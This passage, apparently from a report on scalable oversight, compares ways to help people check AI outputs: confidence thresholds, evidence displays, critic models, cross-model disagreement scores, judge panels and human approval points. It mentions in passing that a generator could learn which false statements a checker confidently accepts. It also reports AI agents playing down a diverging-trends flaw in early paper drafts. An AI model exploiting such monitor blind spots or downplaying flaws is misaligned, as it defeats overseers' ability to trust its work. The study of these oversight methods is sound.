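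The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Without AI help, 475 people hired online completed 25.2 ratings an hour, and their ratings were right 75.1% of the time on average. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI. But people did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Majority of people correct |
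|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Jain and colleagues therefore set a *confidence threshold* of 0.62, keeping the AI's verdict above it and using the people's majority verdict otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, with about 31 fewer errors than the AI made alone. Collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence takes people about 420 hours for all 1,918 sentences, but only 60 to 110 hours for the 280 below the threshold, depending on how much longer these harder sentences take.

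If the threshold is too high, people overrule the AI on sentences where it is more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The method also requires that the AI's confidence reflect its accuracy, which may not be true of many systems.

Under this rule, people never check the AI's confident mistakes. By the figures above, the AI's confidence was above 0.62 in about 125 of its 236 errors. If a generator learned which false statements the AI checker confidently accepts, it could produce more of them without anybody noticing. An overseer should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

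### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They hired people from the same online pool, including some from the first experiment, and divided them into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's research. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

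| Help shown | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people a lot when the AI was right, but misled many of them when it was wrong. (The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) People over-relied on the AI even though the display warned that the verdict could be incorrect. They also did so when they saw the verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning, but there was no clear over-reliance when they saw the verdict alone. Offering a bonus for accurate ratings didn't reduce over-reliance.

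Showing only search results and quotations was the one kind of help that clearly raised accuracy. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the reader can draw a different one. This matters most for the sentences that the threshold sends to people, since the AI was wrong about 40% of those.

Another group saw two versions of the AI's research, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This one-round debate avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help people when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people without help, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants may have ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as any other display. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence against better-designed debates.

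To combine assistance with the threshold, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The raters' majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

### Why assistance stopped helping

By a third round of experiments, many participants had practised the task. Without help, individual ratings on the full set were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. Practised checkers can probably find good evidence themselves, so the AI's searches help them less and following its mistakes reduces their accuracy more.

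Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from first-round participants, but the later test with quotations was open to people from all the earlier experiments. In the third round, combining the threshold with unassisted people gave 90.3%, despite fewer ratings per sentence. An employer might therefore get much of the benefit by training checkers, and should keep testing whether AI help still improves their work.

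### Critics that look for faults

A *critic model* points out possible faults in a piece of work, so that a person can check those instead of searching for faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested an early version at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). With the model's help, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts. They also found 50% more of the intended flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. But the models seemed better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

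OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to add subtle bugs to AI-written code and describe each one, so the researchers knew which bugs to look for. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other programmers from the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. These reviewers wrote shorter reviews than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software involved. More specialized reviewers could surely have done better, but these were the people OpenAI used to check such code.

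CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs, and longer critiques contained more of them as well as more real ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + b × number of problems reported

A higher value of b favours longer critiques. The best value depends on how much time a false alarm wastes. If each reported problem takes ten minutes to check, a short critique with five problems, four of them real, takes 50 minutes. A longer one with 15 problems, six of them real, takes 150 minutes. Each of the two additional real problems therefore takes 50 minutes to find, which is worthwhile for a security hole but probably not for a spelling mistake in an error message.

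People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, partly because they deleted some of its comments. In this experiment, people were more useful for filtering CriticGPT's reports than for finding bugs it had missed.

A critic saves an overseer little time if it correctly calls an answer flawed but blames the wrong part, because the overseer will look there and find nothing. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well models locate errors, using solutions in which experts had marked them. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for one clinician. On arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model found the fault in 40% of cases and human experts in 26%. The experts often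 disagreed about what was wrong, so the task may be partly ambiguous. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Judging flawed research plans

Newer models still make mistakes when judging whether an experiment could support its conclusion. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took plans for experiments from published machine-learning papers and used AI to add one serious flaw to a copy of each, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The typical plan was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of it. Models had to choose the sounder plan in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

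Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the errors may be defensible, because a check by people with graduate training suggested that only about 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for several models, which lowered the scores.

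These models were right 86% to 88% of the time when each order counts separately. Together, the two measures imply that the models gave inconsistent answers on roughly 14% to 20% of the pairs and chose the flawed plan both times on 2% to 7%. An overseer could therefore have a model compare each pair of plans in both orders, and send a person only the pairs with inconsistent answers.

An overseer reviewing a real research plan rarely has a nearly identical, sounder copy to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it scored the sound one higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is probably closer to what an overseer can expect, although a real plan may have several flaws.

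The models often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight. They excused it as standard practice, or treated a flawed plan as more rigorous because it was more detailed. Two other models did much better on hard pairs when they were told that one plan was flawed and what type of flaw it had. Asking a critic to look for particular faults, such as an unfair comparison, may therefore work better than asking whether a plan is sound. It could also produce more false alarms, which this test couldn't measure because every pair included a plan with an added flaw.

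### When disagreement signals an error

A model's own uncertainty gives no warning when it is confidently wrong, but a second model may assign the answer a low probability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turned this into a score that requires the second model only to read the answer, not to write anything. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t a probability of p_t, the score is

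exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

For a one-token answer, this is 1/p. Suppose the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model assigns "1942" a probability of 2%, the score is 50. The correct answer, "1941", would score 1.25 if the second model assigned it a probability of 80%. An overseer can check the answers with the highest scores first.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, averaged over 15 pairs of models. Ranking answers by the first model's own uncertainty gave 59%, and chance would give 50%. The score worked less well on school mathematics, at 62%. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers gave 90%, but that takes more computation.

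Disagreement between two models fails to reveal errors when both lack the same knowledge. For one pair answering trivia questions, disagreement scored 42%, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 85%. The experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for larger ones.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Agreement among several AI judges is a weaker reason to skip human review if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

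Let k be the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The number of effective votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar tests the best judge beat the panel. An overseer needs some correct answers to identify the best judge, but can then do without the other eight.

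People often disagree about questions like these, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Such disagreement doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Five weaker open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the stronger models.

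These averages allow a rough estimate of what an overseer gains by having people check the cases where two judges disagree. Suppose a strong judge decides 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong.

| Second judge | Cases where the judges disagree | First judge's errors among them | First judge's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | about 65 | 32 | 48 |
| A weaker model | about 350 | 44 | 36 |

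The second strong judge makes much better use of people's time than the weaker judge does. Half of the 65 cases it sends them contain an error by the first judge, whereas 65 random cases would contain about five. The weaker judge exposes 12 more errors, but people must check 285 more cases. Its 350 cases contain only moderately more errors than a random sample of 350, which would contain 28. A second judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate.

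Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they combined six strong models with the five weaker ones. The mixed panel was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% versus 68.0%). An overseer should therefore test a panel on cases with known answers before relying on it.

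### Human decisions in AI-run social science

People can also make decisions at fixed points while AI does the work. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with AI agents that carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the unconstrained version, the agents wrote their own code to prepare and analyse the data, and moved between steps without approval. In the constrained version, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Both versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

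The experiment had 280 runs. In the main part, which ran each version 100 times, expert reviewers found serious failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The difference was largest for a set of Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, where the rates were 88% and 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's decisions help most with data that the model has rarely seen in training.

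The comparison favours the constrained version, because a run counted as a success if a person refused to publish a flawed paper, and the unconstrained version had no way to refuse. Rejecting every paper would have produced a failure rate of zero. Of the constrained runs, 35% lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had this defect but didn't count as failures. Stopping a bad paper still benefits anyone who might have relied on it. The constraints also seem to have improved the research, since 65% of the constrained runs had a credible method, compared with only 31% of the unconstrained ones.

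The other 80 runs tested the fixed programs and the human decisions separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows how often they failed.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The fixed programs halved the failure rate even without human decisions, so they may have helped at least as much as the human decisions did. The numbers are too small to be sure. With fixed programs, for example, human decisions reduced the failures from seven runs to four, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also didn't record how long people spent on each decision, so the benefit per hour is unknown.

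One run shows how fixed programs and people can complement each other. The agents wanted to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, by comparing insured rural people with city dwellers. This works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. A standard calculation showed that they had been diverging before the scheme began. The agents played this down in their early drafts, but the person in charge refused to approve the paper, and didn't have to search for the flaw because the calculation had already exposed it.

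### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost reduced | Measured gain | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending people low-confidence cases | Time spent on cases the AI judges better | 89.3% correct, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone | Confident errors never reach a person |
| Showing evidence without a verdict | Finding relevant sources | 73.3% correct on uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% without help | No clear benefit for practised checkers |
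| Critic models | Noticing and locating faults | About 50% more flaws found in summaries | Imaginary faults, and real ones the critic can't explain |
| Disagreement between two models | Choosing which answers to check | Wrong answers scored above right ones 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty | Errors that both models share |
| Panels of AI judges | Human time spent judging | Little or no gain over the best single judge on three tests | Unanimous verdicts wrong 9.1% of the time on one test |
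| Fixed programs with human decisions | Following every step of a project, and undoing work based on a flawed plan | Failures in 16% of runs, compared with 72% | Weak methods remained common, and the failure rate doesn't count papers that people refused |
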